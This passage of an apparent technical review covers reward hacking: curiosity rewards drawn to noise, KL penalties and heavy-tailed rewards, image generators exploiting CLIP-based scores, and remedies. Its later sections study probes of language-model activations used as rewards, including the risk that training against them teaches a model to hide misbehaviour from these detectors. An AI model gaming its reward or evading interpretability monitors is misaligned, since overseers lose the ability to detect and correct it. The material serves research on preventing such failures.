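Curiosity-Critic had the lowest error of the methods not told the noise level and was also the fastest. Its error fell below 3.0 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for random network distillation given the position. In the last 5,000 steps, it spent 70.9% of its time on the learnable side, compared with 42.6% for random moves. The critic learns from the same second errors that the one-step reward subtracts directly, so much of its advantage probably comes from averaging them over many visits and neighbouring cells.

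However, the grid is easy to explore. It has no walls, and moving at random did nearly as well as the better methods. The comparison also left out the closest alternatives, predicted variance and disagreement between several predictors. The poor result for rewarding visits to rarely visited cells can't be due to noise, because pixel noise doesn't affect visit counts. This suggests that the results also depend on how well the policy learned from each reward.

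Bhaskara and Wang argue that the critic corrects its own mistakes. If it underestimates the noise somewhere, the reward there stays high, so the agent returns and the critic gets more data. But this correction fails when the critic overestimates the noise in a place that the agent could learn, because the low reward keeps the agent away and the critic gets little data to fix its estimate. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method in large environments such as Atari games.

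### Disagreement among several predictors

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, avoid estimating the noise. They train K = 5 predictors g₁ to g₅ that start from different random weights and learn from different random samples of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance among their predictions:

r = (1/K) Σ_k ‖g_k(s, a) − ḡ(s, a)‖²

where ḡ is the average prediction. In a new place, each predictor makes a different guess. In a familiar place they agree. In front of a random screen they should also come to agree, because each learns to predict the average picture.

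This happens quickly with the 200 random pixels. After n visits, the prediction of a model that averages the pictures it has seen has a variance of 0.25/n per pixel, or 50/n in total. With five such predictors, the expected reward is 4/5 of that total, or 40/n. After 100 visits, the expected reward has dropped to 0.4, while the squared prediction error is still about 50.

Pathak and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, and an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward based on prediction error stayed higher for the 1, while the reward based on disagreement fell to nearly zero for both. In the maze with the television and the channel button, agents rewarded for disagreement learned to reach the goal faster than those rewarded for prediction error. Without the television, the two groups did about equally well.

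This reward doesn't contain the outcome s′, so the gradient can pass directly from the predictors to the action, as it does when an image generator trains on a reward network. A robot arm trained this way touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, against 17% for random actions and 1% for an arm rewarded for prediction error. But the prediction-error arm learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, so the gap between the two arms reflects the training method as well as the reward.

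The most obvious drawback is having to train five networks instead of one. The method also assumes that the predictors settle on the same average. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot playing with a bunch of keys, whose movements are extremely hard to predict, though not random. Five networks that each learn a different rough approximation could disagree about the keys for a long time. The predictors may also disagree if the screen already shows a new random picture when they make their guess, because that picture is an unfamiliar input. If all five make the same mistake, the reward is zero even though there is something left to learn.

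### Making the reward impossible to collect twice

The last remedy leaves the measure of novelty largely as it is and changes how the agent gets paid for it. Potential-based shaping, which goes back to work by Ng and colleagues in 1999, assigns each state a value φ, the potential, and rewards only changes in it:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, the television has a potential of 7.07, and the rest of the maze has a potential of 0. The agent receives a reward of 0.99 × 7.07 = 7.00 when it arrives at the television. Every further step in front of it brings a penalty of 0.01 × 7.07, or about 0.07. The discounted sum of those penalties cancels the 7.00, so watching forever has a total discounted reward of 0, compared with 707 under the plain reward. Leaving and coming back doesn't help either, because the agent loses the potential when it leaves.

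*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends this to potentials that depend on everything the agent has experienced, such as the number of different places it has visited. The paper proves that if such a potential never falls and has an upper limit, the best policy under the combined reward ends up arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task. This is because the potential must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on it can hardly favour one policy over another.

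Prediction error rises and falls, so it doesn't qualify directly. Lidayan and colleagues split curiosity into two potentials. The first is a fixed model's error on the current state, which makes unfamiliar states attractive. The second is the learning model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of test cases, which rewards real improvement. The designer can occasionally refresh the fixed model and the test cases, but only between episodes. The calculation above applies to the first potential, and watching television can't raise the second indefinitely.

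The guarantee covers where training should end up, but not whether the agent explores well on the way. In a standard test called Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to build up speed by first driving up the opposite slope. When Lidayan and colleagues rewarded distance from the bottom of the valley, the car learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it ended the episode and stopped the rewards. Using the same distance as a potential prevented this but didn't help the car learn, possibly because the car lost reward each time it rolled back. Using the greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over time, did help, though finding that version took some insight into the task.

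Shaping also requires a separate task reward, because the theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policy for that reward. An agent trained on novelty alone has no such reward, and once a bounded potential levels off, it has no reason to prefer one behaviour over another. For such an agent, disagreement or an estimate of the noise is more useful.

### Distance between texts

Embeddings offer a simpler measure of novelty for a language model. If y is a new text and y′ runs over the texts that the model wrote before, a designer can use

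r(y) = 1 − max over y′ of cos(f(y), f(y′))

Random text can have the same effect as the television, even though this reward doesn't use prediction error. A string of unrelated words can lie far from every earlier text, and there are more such strings than a model could ever write. Unlike the agent in the maze, a language model can produce the noise itself rather than having to find it. This reward can also fail as CLIP scores do, if a small change in wording moves the embedding a long way without changing the content.

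The remedies for prediction error don't carry over easily, since most of them rely on the difference between what a predictor can and can't learn. A more natural safeguard is to reward novelty only when the text also passes a separate test of quality. Similarly, Wang and colleagues rewarded critics for resembling a human critique only when the critics had picked the right answer. The test has to be applied to each text on its own, because comparing texts with each other doesn't penalise repetition within one. When Krishnan and Evans penalised similar posts, their model responded by repeating phrases within a post.

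## Methods that limit exploitation, and how well they work

The most common safeguard is the KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. This discourages an image generator from making nearly the same picture for every prompt, since that would require moving far from that starting point. Other methods try to make the reward itself harder to exploit.

### The KL penalty and its optimum

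The KL divergence measures how far a policy p has moved from the starting model p₀:

KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / p₀(x) )

It is zero when the two behave identically and large when p often produces outputs that p₀ rarely produces. Training with the penalty maximises the average reward minus b times this divergence, where b sets the strength. The best policy is

p*(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is that, for any policy p, the quantity being maximised equals b·log Z − b·KL(p ‖ p*). Only the second term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals p*.

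Suppose that one in a million of the starting model's outputs exploits the reward, and that these outputs score 2 points more than all the others. With b = 0.2, the formula multiplies their odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so they make up about 2% of the trained policy's output. With b = 0.1, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and they outnumber the others by about 485 to 1. They make up half of the output at b ≈ 0.145. To choose b safely, a designer would have to know how common the exploits are and how high they score, but this information is usually unavailable.

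The formula also applies equally to real improvements and exploits. If b is low enough to make a rare but much better picture common, it makes an equally rare exploit with the same score just as common.

CLIP scores vary so little that b must be much smaller for them. The failed sunglasses edit scored 0.085 higher than the successful one. With b = 0.01, that difference multiplies the odds of the failed edit relative to the successful one by e^8.5, or about 4,900.

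### The penalty on an aesthetic predictor

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, tested the penalty with LAION's aesthetic predictor as the reward. Their training method comes from the formula for p*. For two pictures x and y made from the same prompt, Z cancels, and the best policy satisfies

log( p(x)/p₀(x) ) − log( p(y)/p₀(y) ) = ( r(x) − r(y) ) / b

The generator trains to make the left side equal the right side.

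Each run trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 45 animal names and scored 128,000 pictures. DDPO, which has no penalty, ended up making similar pictures for every animal. PRDP with a penalty weight of 0.1 did the same and reached an even higher aesthetic score. With a weight of 10, PRDP's pictures still matched their prompts, and the aesthetic score rose well above the starting model's. The published code averages the log ratios over 50 denoising steps instead of summing them, so a weight of 10 corresponds to at most b = 0.2 in the formula.

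The comparison between the two weights is better evidence than the comparison with DDPO, because DDPO also differs from PRDP in how it trains. Deng and colleagues used HPSv2, PickScore and sample pictures to judge how well the output matched the prompt.

The aesthetic predictor scores images without using the prompt. The starting model does use it, and would rarely make the same picture for "wolf" and "camel", so the penalty partly corrects this failure by keeping the trained model close to the starting model. The penalty should help less with flaws that the starting model already produces often, such as malformed hands.

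The penalty can also block most of the learning. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 with PickScore as the reward. The score rose from 21.70 to 22.82 without a penalty, but only to 21.84 with one, an eighth of the gain. When the reward was accuracy at drawing requested text, accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91 without the penalty and to 0.80 with it. Some of the lost PickScore gain was presumably exploitation, but Mao and colleagues thought the pictures made with the penalty also looked worse. They found the penalty's strength hard to set, because a large penalty restricts learning and a small one doesn't prevent hacking.

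### When a small divergence is not enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can exploit a heavy-tailed reward even while staying extremely close to the starting model. Very high scores under such a reward are rare, but not exponentially rare.

Suppose that the starting model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. A new policy behaves as before 99% of the time and spends the other 1% on outputs that score above 1,000. This raises its average reward by about 10 or more. Those outputs had a starting probability of one in a billion, so the divergence is roughly

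0.01 × log( 0.01 / 10⁻⁹ ) ≈ 0.16

Another policy could score above a million on one in every 100,000 outputs, which would gain about the same reward with a divergence of only 0.0003. Since the divergence can shrink towards zero in this way, no penalty strength rules out such policies. In the formula for the best policy, Z becomes infinite, so no best policy exists.

If the chance of scoring above t is instead e⁻ᵗ, both policies would have a divergence of about 10, and aiming for rarer scores would no longer reduce the divergence needed for the same gain.

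The theorem requires the reward to be heavy-tailed on the starting model's outputs, to have a finite average there, and to depend only on the finished output. Each action must also have a fixed result, as when a language model adds a token to a text. Concluding that the extra reward is worthless also requires that true quality not be heavy-tailed, so that a tiny divergence can't change its average much. The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to raise both the reward and the divergence.

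A cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so it can't fail in this way, but every CLIP exploit in this report happened within that bound.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models for language. Most of the score distributions they sampled looked roughly normal, though one, for random text, was ambiguous. They then used an adversarial attack to search for high-scoring text. The best result scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary outputs, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of about 13 while raising the average score by about 0.02.

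A second theorem shows that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the reward's error and true quality are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. But other researchers have seen quality fall as language models optimised their reward. Kwa and colleagues, who found no clear heavy tails in the reward models they tested, suspect that the independence assumption fails because outputs with large errors also tend to be bad. The noise images that score highly on CLIP fit this pattern.

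### Lowering steep scores

Kim and Sim, who linked scores that depend on fine details to worse results on other preference models, also developed a remedy. Their method, which they presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, replaces a picture's reward with the lowest reward among its close neighbours:

r_flat(x) = min over ‖δ‖ < ρ of r(x + δ) ≈ r( x − ρ ∇r(x) / ‖∇r(x)‖ )

The approximation takes one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. For small ρ, the result is about r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖, the ordinary reward minus a penalty for steepness. With ρ = 0.01, a picture with a reward of 0.35 and a gradient of length 8 gets a flattened reward of 0.27. A picture with a reward of 0.30 and a gradient of length 1 gets 0.29, so it now ranks higher.

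The full method, RSA-FT, also shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward most, and trains on pictures made with the shifted weights. It does not require retraining the reward network. FuseDream averages over altered copies of a picture for a similar purpose, but its alterations are random rather than chosen to lower the reward as much as possible.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two direct-gradient methods, AlignProp and ReFL. Both trained on HPSv2.

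| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.03 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.79 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.90 |

Plain AlignProp raised HPSv2.1, the training score, but lowered PickScore, which is a sign of exploitation. RSA-FT reversed the drop in PickScore, but it also raised HPSv2.1 by 7 points. A remedy that only blocked exploits should leave the training score the same or lower it, so part of the benefit probably comes from better optimisation. Plain AlignProp had barely improved on the untrained model, so there was a lot of room to optimise better. RSA-FT's gains over ReFL, a stronger baseline, were much smaller. On Stable Diffusion 3, it raised ReFL's PickScore only from 22.37 to 22.41, about the untrained model's score.

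Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare pictures that two larger generators made with and without RSA-FT. The participants chose the RSA-FT pictures 57% to 65% of the time for visual quality and 57% to 68% of the time for matching the prompt, but Kim and Sim say the study is too small for firm conclusions.

RSA-FT targets scores that depend on tiny changes, so it should do little about exploits that people can see. Changing the pixels slightly does not remove the text "sixx ttutttas" above the turtles or an exaggerated painterly style.

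### A reward network that keeps learning

A frozen reward network makes the same mistake every time, so a policy that finds the mistake can keep using it. Mao and colleagues' method, Adv-GRPO, retrains the reward network while the generator trains. It needs reference images that show what good output looks like, and Mao and colleagues made eight per prompt with another generator, Qwen-Image. The reward network R learns to score the references highly and the policy's pictures low by minimising

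−E[ log R(reference) ] − E[ log(1 − R(generated)) ]

Adv-GRPO keeps retraining its reward network to tell the generator's pictures from reference pictures. If the generator starts producing an artefact that raises its score, the references won't contain it, so the next update lowers the score of pictures that do. A natural language autoencoder also keeps retraining the network that supplies its reward, but both of its networks benefit from sharing a private code. Adv-GRPO trains the two networks against each other, so a code that only the generator used would help the reward network identify its pictures.

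One version starts from PickScore and retrains the last two layers of its image encoder only when generated pictures outscore the references on average. Another uses DINO, an image encoder trained on pictures without captions. It keeps DINO frozen and trains a small readout on top to distinguish references from generated pictures, using the embeddings of the whole picture and of randomly chosen patches.

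With PickScore as the reward, training with a fixed reward and with an updated one gave almost the same final PickScore, 22.82 and 22.78. But when twelve experts compared pairs of pictures, they preferred the image quality of the model trained with the updated reward 70% of the time. Its image quality was still below that of Stable Diffusion 3 before this training, so updating the reward reduced the bias in PickScore but didn't remove it.

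The DINO experiment compared Adv-GRPO with a plain similarity reward, the cosine between the DINO embeddings of the generated picture and a reference. The experts preferred Adv-GRPO 66.3% of the time for quality and 75.2% for aesthetics. Both rewards used the same encoder, so the encoder alone can't explain the difference. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating the reward, because only the updated reward also used image patches.

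Mao and colleagues also tested whether the reference images alone explain the improvement. They trained the same generator directly on those images, without any reward, and the experts still preferred Adv-GRPO more than 70% of the time for quality and aesthetics.

The size of the expert study is unclear because *The Image as Its Own Reward* reports 12,000 judgments over ten comparisons, while its supplement reports 300. If the 300 were spread evenly, each comparison would have about 30 judgments, and the 66.3% would have a margin of error of about 17 points, though the result for aesthetics would still be clear.

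The method also changes the goal, because training now rewards resemblance to Qwen-Image's pictures, including any faults they have. Since the reward keeps changing, a rising score no longer shows progress, and the designer needs a separate, fixed measure of it.

### Stopping early and scoring every step

Stopping training before the pictures deteriorate requires no new reward, but someone has to notice when they start to get worse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* that this usually means inspecting pictures during training, which is hard to do at scale.

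One suspected cause of exploitation is giving every denoising step the same final score. TDPO instead trains a small network, called a critic, to predict the final score from each intermediate picture, and rewards each step with the final score minus that prediction. The critic takes embeddings from the reward network's own encoder as input, which saves memory, but it can't use any information the encoder leaves out.

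An extended version periodically resets part of the critic to random starting values. Earlier work on reinforcement learning had recommended resetting dormant neurons, which hardly respond to any input. In this case, resetting dormant neurons made over-optimisation worse, while resetting active ones reduced it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that active neurons retain biases from early training and that dormant ones limit over-optimisation. The experiments provide stronger evidence for the effect of the resets than for this explanation.

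The TDPO experiments measured exploitation by training on one reward and tracking another. At the same aesthetic score, TDPO's pictures scored higher on ImageReward than those from DDPO or AlignProp, and resetting active neurons helped more than a KL penalty did. Comparing methods at the same aesthetic score is better than comparing only their final scores, because a method can't look safer just by learning less. However, the experiments did not include human ratings of the pictures.

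### Conservative reward models

A designer who fits a readout to a limited set of ratings can lower its score wherever the ratings say little. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, subtract an estimate of the uncertainty:

r_cons(x) = r̂(x) − g(x)

Here r̂ is the fitted reward and g is a bound on its error. If the bound holds, the conservative reward never exceeds the true one. A simpler version fits several readouts to random resamples of the ratings and uses the lowest score. Disagreement among the readouts therefore lowers the reward, unlike in some novelty rewards, which increase when networks disagree.

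Uehara and colleagues add a KL penalty to their uncertainty estimate because the two safeguards address different failures. The penalty keeps outputs realistic, but a realistic picture can still be unlike anything the raters saw. The uncertainty estimate guards against that case but is less effective at keeping outputs realistic.

The tests covered DNA sequences, RNA sequences and images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. For images, the readout learned from ratings of photographs, and the measure was the LAION aesthetic score, set to zero if the model LLaVA didn't find the requested object. The conservative versions did better than ordinary training against the fitted reward in all three tests.

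The bound is hard to guarantee for an embedding-based reward. All the readouts in the picture test used CLIP embeddings. If CLIP gives a clean picture and a defective one the same embedding, every readout scores them equally, so the readouts don't disagree about which is better. The method can detect when there are too few ratings, but not when the encoder has discarded relevant information.

### Optimising one picture at a time

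Direct noise optimisation (DNO) keeps the generator frozen and adjusts its random starting noise until the picture scores highly. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested DNO on generating a picture of a fly with a high aesthetic score. The resulting picture scored highly but contained no fly.

DNO limits how unusual the noise can be. Zhai and colleagues show that this isn't enough, because nearly identical noise can lead to very different pictures. MIRA instead penalises an estimate of the KL divergence between the pictures that the adjusted noise and the original noise would produce. The exact divergence takes too much computation, and the estimate can be negative, although a true KL divergence can't be.

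MIRA's pictures stayed closer to the original generator's than DNO's did, with a distance of 0.063 against 0.281. In a study with 100 people, participants preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's 80.3% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the aesthetic reward. They preferred MIRA's only 55.75% of the time on the larger generator SDXL with HPSv2 as the reward. HPSv2 takes the prompt into account, so there may have been less exploitation to prevent.

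### Judges that share the reward's errors

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from other networks' scores. The table leaves out scores from the reward used in training.

| Method | Automatic judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| PRDP | HPSv2, PickScore | None |
| RSA-FT | PickScore, ImageReward | 17 |
| Adv-GRPO | Tests of lettering and objects | 12 experts |
| TDPO | ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 | None |
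| Conservative reward | LAION predictor, LLaVA | None |
| MIRA | GPT-4o | 100 |

HPSv2, PickScore and the LAION predictor all build on CLIP, so one used as a judge can share errors with another used for training. The training score can be written as q + c + u and the judge's score as q + c + v, where q is real quality, c is the error both networks make, and u and v are errors that only one of them makes. Training can raise q, c and u. Comparing the two scores can reveal a gain in u, which raises only the training score, but it can't distinguish a gain in c from a gain in q, because either one raises both scores equally.

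c probably varies with the kind of error. Clark and colleagues' runs suggest that PickScore and HPSv2 reward partly different things. But in Hong and colleagues' test with malformed bodies and objects, neither HPS nor the aesthetic predictor could distinguish the clean pictures from the defective ones. Both would probably fail to detect such defects if a remedy left them in place.

Mao and colleagues compared plain training on PickScore with Adv-GRPO using DINO. The PickScore-trained model had the higher PickScore (22.82 against 21.90), but experts preferred the image quality of the Adv-GRPO model 93.5% of the time. Because the first model was trained to raise its PickScore, this is evidence of exploitation rather than of an error PickScore shares with other scorers. Scoring the same images with HPSv2 would show whether another CLIP-based scorer also ranks the PickScore-trained model higher.

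A fall in a related judge's score is good evidence of hacking, as when PickScore dropped under plain AlignProp, but a rise is weaker evidence of improvement. The case for PRDP is fairly strong because its main claim is that a gross failure, ignoring the prompt, went away. The case for TDPO is weaker because it depends on smaller differences in score.

General-purpose models may be better judges. GPT-4o chose MIRA over DNO 80.0% of the time on animal prompts with the aesthetic reward, almost the same rate as in the human study. This is only one comparison, though, and the failure was easy to see. None of the three human studies compared a remedy with an ordinary KL penalty at the same reward, so it is unclear how much the newer methods improve on this simplest one.

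## Probe readings of a language model as a reward

Probes read a property such as falsehood from a language model's activations. Researchers developed them mainly to inspect models, because activations can reveal things that a model's text doesn't. A probe can also supply a reward, but training on it may make the probe less reliable as a tool for noticing when a model misbehaves, a risk that training on a CLIP score doesn't have.

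### How a probe becomes a reward

To train a probe, a researcher labels a set of texts for the property, runs them through the language model and records the activations h at one layer. The simplest probe turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training fits the weights w and the constant b to the labels and leaves the language model unchanged. For example, with h = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5, the sum is 1.5 and p is 0.82. If p is the probability that a claim is false, 1 − p can serve as a reward for writing true claims.

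A few hundred examples can be enough to train a probe, because the language model has already extracted most of the relevant information. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted linear probes to the small language model Qwen3-1.7B to grade answers to science questions. The probes' F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.767 after training on 50 questions, 0.805 after 100 and 0.834 after 1,000. With 1,000 questions, using a small neural network instead of a linear probe raised the score only to 0.840.

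An ordinary reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training, works in almost the same way. A language model reads the question and the answer, and a linear readout of its last-layer activations gives the score r. Developers typically fit it to people's choices between two answers, y and y′, using

P(people prefer y to y′) = σ( r(y) − r(y′) )

The main difference is that this training adjusts the whole network as well as the readout. Prasad and colleagues see that as a weakness, because a large network can fit a limited set of ratings in many ways, some of which a policy can exploit. A small readout can fit them in fewer ways. But the probes in their Goodfire experiment were not tiny. The one that graded corrections combined activations from many tokens and was trained on 489,260 labelled examples.

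An accurate probe doesn't necessarily make a good reward. For a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. A linear probe identified correct solutions almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that training against a probe can make it unreliable, and that patterned errors did more harm than equally frequent random ones.

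Internal readings can also help training. The forum post *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL* describes adding them, token by token, to an ordinary reward for correct answers. With this reward, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 64% to 83% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It reached only 76% when the same readings were used to score whole answers. The result needs repeating, since the model did not improve in the first 232 training steps and did so only after the learning rate was changed.

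### Finding and correcting false claims

The Goodfire experiment, published in February 2026, is the most detailed test of probes as rewards. Gemma-3-12B-IT first wrote several answers to each of about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, extracted about 5 million checkable claims from these answers and marked 23% of them as unsupported. The rest of this section calls the unsupported claims false. Gemma then tried to repair them, and Gemini graded the repairs.

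Before training, Gemma kept about 40% of the false claims. Only 15% of its attempted corrections succeeded, compared with 69% of its retractions.

Prasad and colleagues used Gemini's labels to train four probes. Each round of reward training then had four steps:

1. The policy writes an answer, and a frozen copy of the starting model reads it. One probe predicts whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it, which picks out names, dates and other checkable details.
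2. Another probe estimates how likely each claim is to be false and flags those at 70% or above.
3. A separate prompt shows the policy a flagged claim and asks it to maintain, retract or correct it. The method collects 32 responses per claim.
4. The frozen copy reads each response. One probe estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error without adding a new one, and another estimates the probability that a retraction withdraws the right thing.

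In one case, an answer gave 2005 instead of 2019 as the year the European Commission blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom. The trained model added that it was not aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005 and advised checking the source. Gemini graded this as a successful retraction.

The probes supplied only part of the reward. The frozen copy also graded each response from its text. An unreadable response received −0.2 and a vague one received 0. A correction could receive up to 0.95 but a retraction only about 0.62, because retractions were easier to learn and the researchers preferred corrections. They also added a KL penalty and an adjustment that steered the policy towards three corrections for every two retractions.

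### Where the 58% came from

On 999 new questions, the full system reduced false claims by 58%. Much of this reduction came from running the probes while the model wrote. The system inserted each correction into the answer, and the model continued from there. For each flagged claim, the model wrote 32 responses. The system chose to retract or correct the claim, depending on which was more common among the responses, and a probe picked the best response of that kind.

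The table follows from the counts that Prasad and colleagues report.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original number |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With corrections placed in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting the claims that the corrections resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

Someone who used the trained model without the probes would therefore get only the first 10 points. The 35 points came from the effect of inserted corrections on later text. Correcting an early mistake stops the model from building on it, and several corrections in the text may also make the model more careful.

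When the starting model used the same probes and inserted its own corrections, its false claims also fell, by about 31% on the same calculation, so reward training accounts for roughly 27 of the 58 points. After reward training, choosing the best of 32 responses made little difference, since a single response gave a reduction of about 57%. Training the model directly on the graded repairs, without a reward, reduced false claims by 39%, though in only one run.

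The probes evidently extract information that Gemma doesn't express in writing. Prasad and colleagues had the untrained model write 256 responses per claim. Choosing the response with the best probe score resolved about 34% of the false claims that the system had caught, while choosing the one that Gemma itself rated highest on a scale of 1 to 10 resolved about 22%. In an earlier version of the experiment, training on Gemma's written ratings made the model produce more false claims.

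Prasad and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might not use such information on its own. It may have learned from tasks like fiction that making things up is sometimes appropriate, its earlier training may have rewarded confident answers, or the parts that check facts may have little influence on the parts that generate text.

### Cost, side effects and remaining doubts

Grading with probes cost $3,818 over the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini to grade the same number of responses, about 9.8 million, would have cost $344,064 in search fees. Neither figure includes the cost of the labels used to train the probes. If each labelling request used one search at the same price, the labels would have cost about $58,000. Including them would make probes five or six times cheaper than Gemini for a single run, rather than 90 times cheaper, although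 later runs could reuse the probes.

A model can avoid false claims by making fewer claims overall, so the researchers counted all the claims in each answer. The starting model made 63.6 claims per answer, and the trained model alone made 63.4. With corrections inserted, the number fell to 59.1. This 7% drop is far too small to explain the 39% fall in false claims at that stage.

Other checks were mostly reassuring. Gemini chose the trained model's answers over those of the starting model 50.9% of the time, and scores on ten standard tests barely changed. The largest drop was from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

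The system wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. The model maintained more than a third of these claims before training but almost none afterwards, because the reward gave no credit for maintaining a claim. The 58% figure is net of this side effect.

About 3% of answers with inserted corrections went badly wrong. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model at one point wrote that it was not familiar with any such case. It then alternated between describing the case and withdrawing what it had written.

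A larger doubt is that Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and evaluated the results, by counting the remaining false claims and comparing the answers. If Gemini is wrong about some kind of claim, the probes can learn the error and the evaluation will miss it. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 randomly chosen labels and grades by hand, which makes gross errors unlikely but may not reveal rare ones.

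They also warn that the results cover only limited training. In their experiment, correcting claims was easier for the policy than evading the probes, but they think further optimisation could change this.

### Choosing less toxic replies

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested probes on a simpler problem. They asked Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, to reply to toxic comments from an online discussion site. To train each probe, they labelled 500 of the model's replies with an existing toxicity classifier that takes only text as input, and averaged the model's activations over each reply.

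For reward training, the model wrote five replies to each comment. A probe picked the least and most toxic replies, and training made the less toxic one more probable relative to the other. In a comparison run, the text classifier picked the replies instead. The researchers then trained fresh probes on the trained model to test whether they could still detect toxicity. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random toxic reply above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

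| How Wehner and Fritz chose the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.93 |
| Average of ten probes | 15% | 0.99 |

The starting model's rate was 23%, so all three methods seem to have helped. But each rate comes from one run and 100 replies, so chance alone can easily move it by 3 or 4 points. The text classifier also had an advantage, because the researchers used the same classifier to measure the result.

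Surprisingly, toxicity stayed easier to read from the model's activations after training with probes than after training with the classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies by probe encourages the model to keep the distinction that the probe uses. That may be right, but the probes chose every pair before training began, using the starting model's activations. Later changes to the activations could not affect which replies were preferred, so these runs are a mild test of whether a probe still works after training.

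Their other experiment was a harder test. It trained the model to imitate toxic comments, as a developer might when using unfiltered text from the internet, and added a penalty for activations that the probe read as toxic:

loss = loss on the text + λ · p(h)

Here h comes from the model being trained, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, and the difference between the two runs was well within chance. With the penalty, the probe used in training had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.97 without it. A newly trained probe reached 0.97, so toxicity was still easy to detect.

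### The case for a ban and the case for research

In 2025, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools, which read what happens inside a network, "the most forbidden technique". The rule, as quoted in Byrnes (2026), *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, is that developers should train only on an AI's final output, never on the process that produced it or on the tool for reading that process. Mowshowitz argues that people use these tools to detect misbehavior, and that training on them teaches the model to hide it. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) applied this warning to Goodfire's plans.

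Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues for experiments on using probe readings as a reward. All training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to accept measures based on outputs but forbid those based on activations. Some goals may be easier to state in terms of activations, such as behaving well for the right reasons rather than just because someone is watching. Nanda also thinks it is unclear whether today's interpretability tools are reliable enough to serve as a final safety check. Nanda leaves open whether developers should train their most capable models this way.

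Nanda also points out that training usually takes the easiest route to a higher reward, so a probe can work if fooling it is harder to learn than the good behaviour. Goodfire's *Intentional design* similarly recommends not fighting gradient descent. This approach suits reducing false claims, since a model can easily learn to write that it isn't sure. The argument is weaker when another part of the reward strongly favours the bad behaviour.

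*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning Systems Will Probably Look Like "Training on Interp"* (2026) accepts that optimising against a detector partly damages it, but argues that some methods may fix a lot of bad behaviour with little harm to interpretability. If so, the details of the setup matter more than whether the reward uses activations.

### Frozen or changing activations

The penalty in the toxicity experiment acts directly on the activations that the probe reads. If θ stands for the model's weights, its gradient contains the product

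λ · (∂p/∂h) · (∂h/∂θ)

so each training step changes the activations in whatever way lowers the reading fastest. Mowshowitz's warning applies most clearly to this setup.

In reinforcement learning, the reward enters the update only as a number, so no gradient flows through the probe. But if the probe reads the policy's own activations, training can still favour texts whose activations happen to give a good reading.

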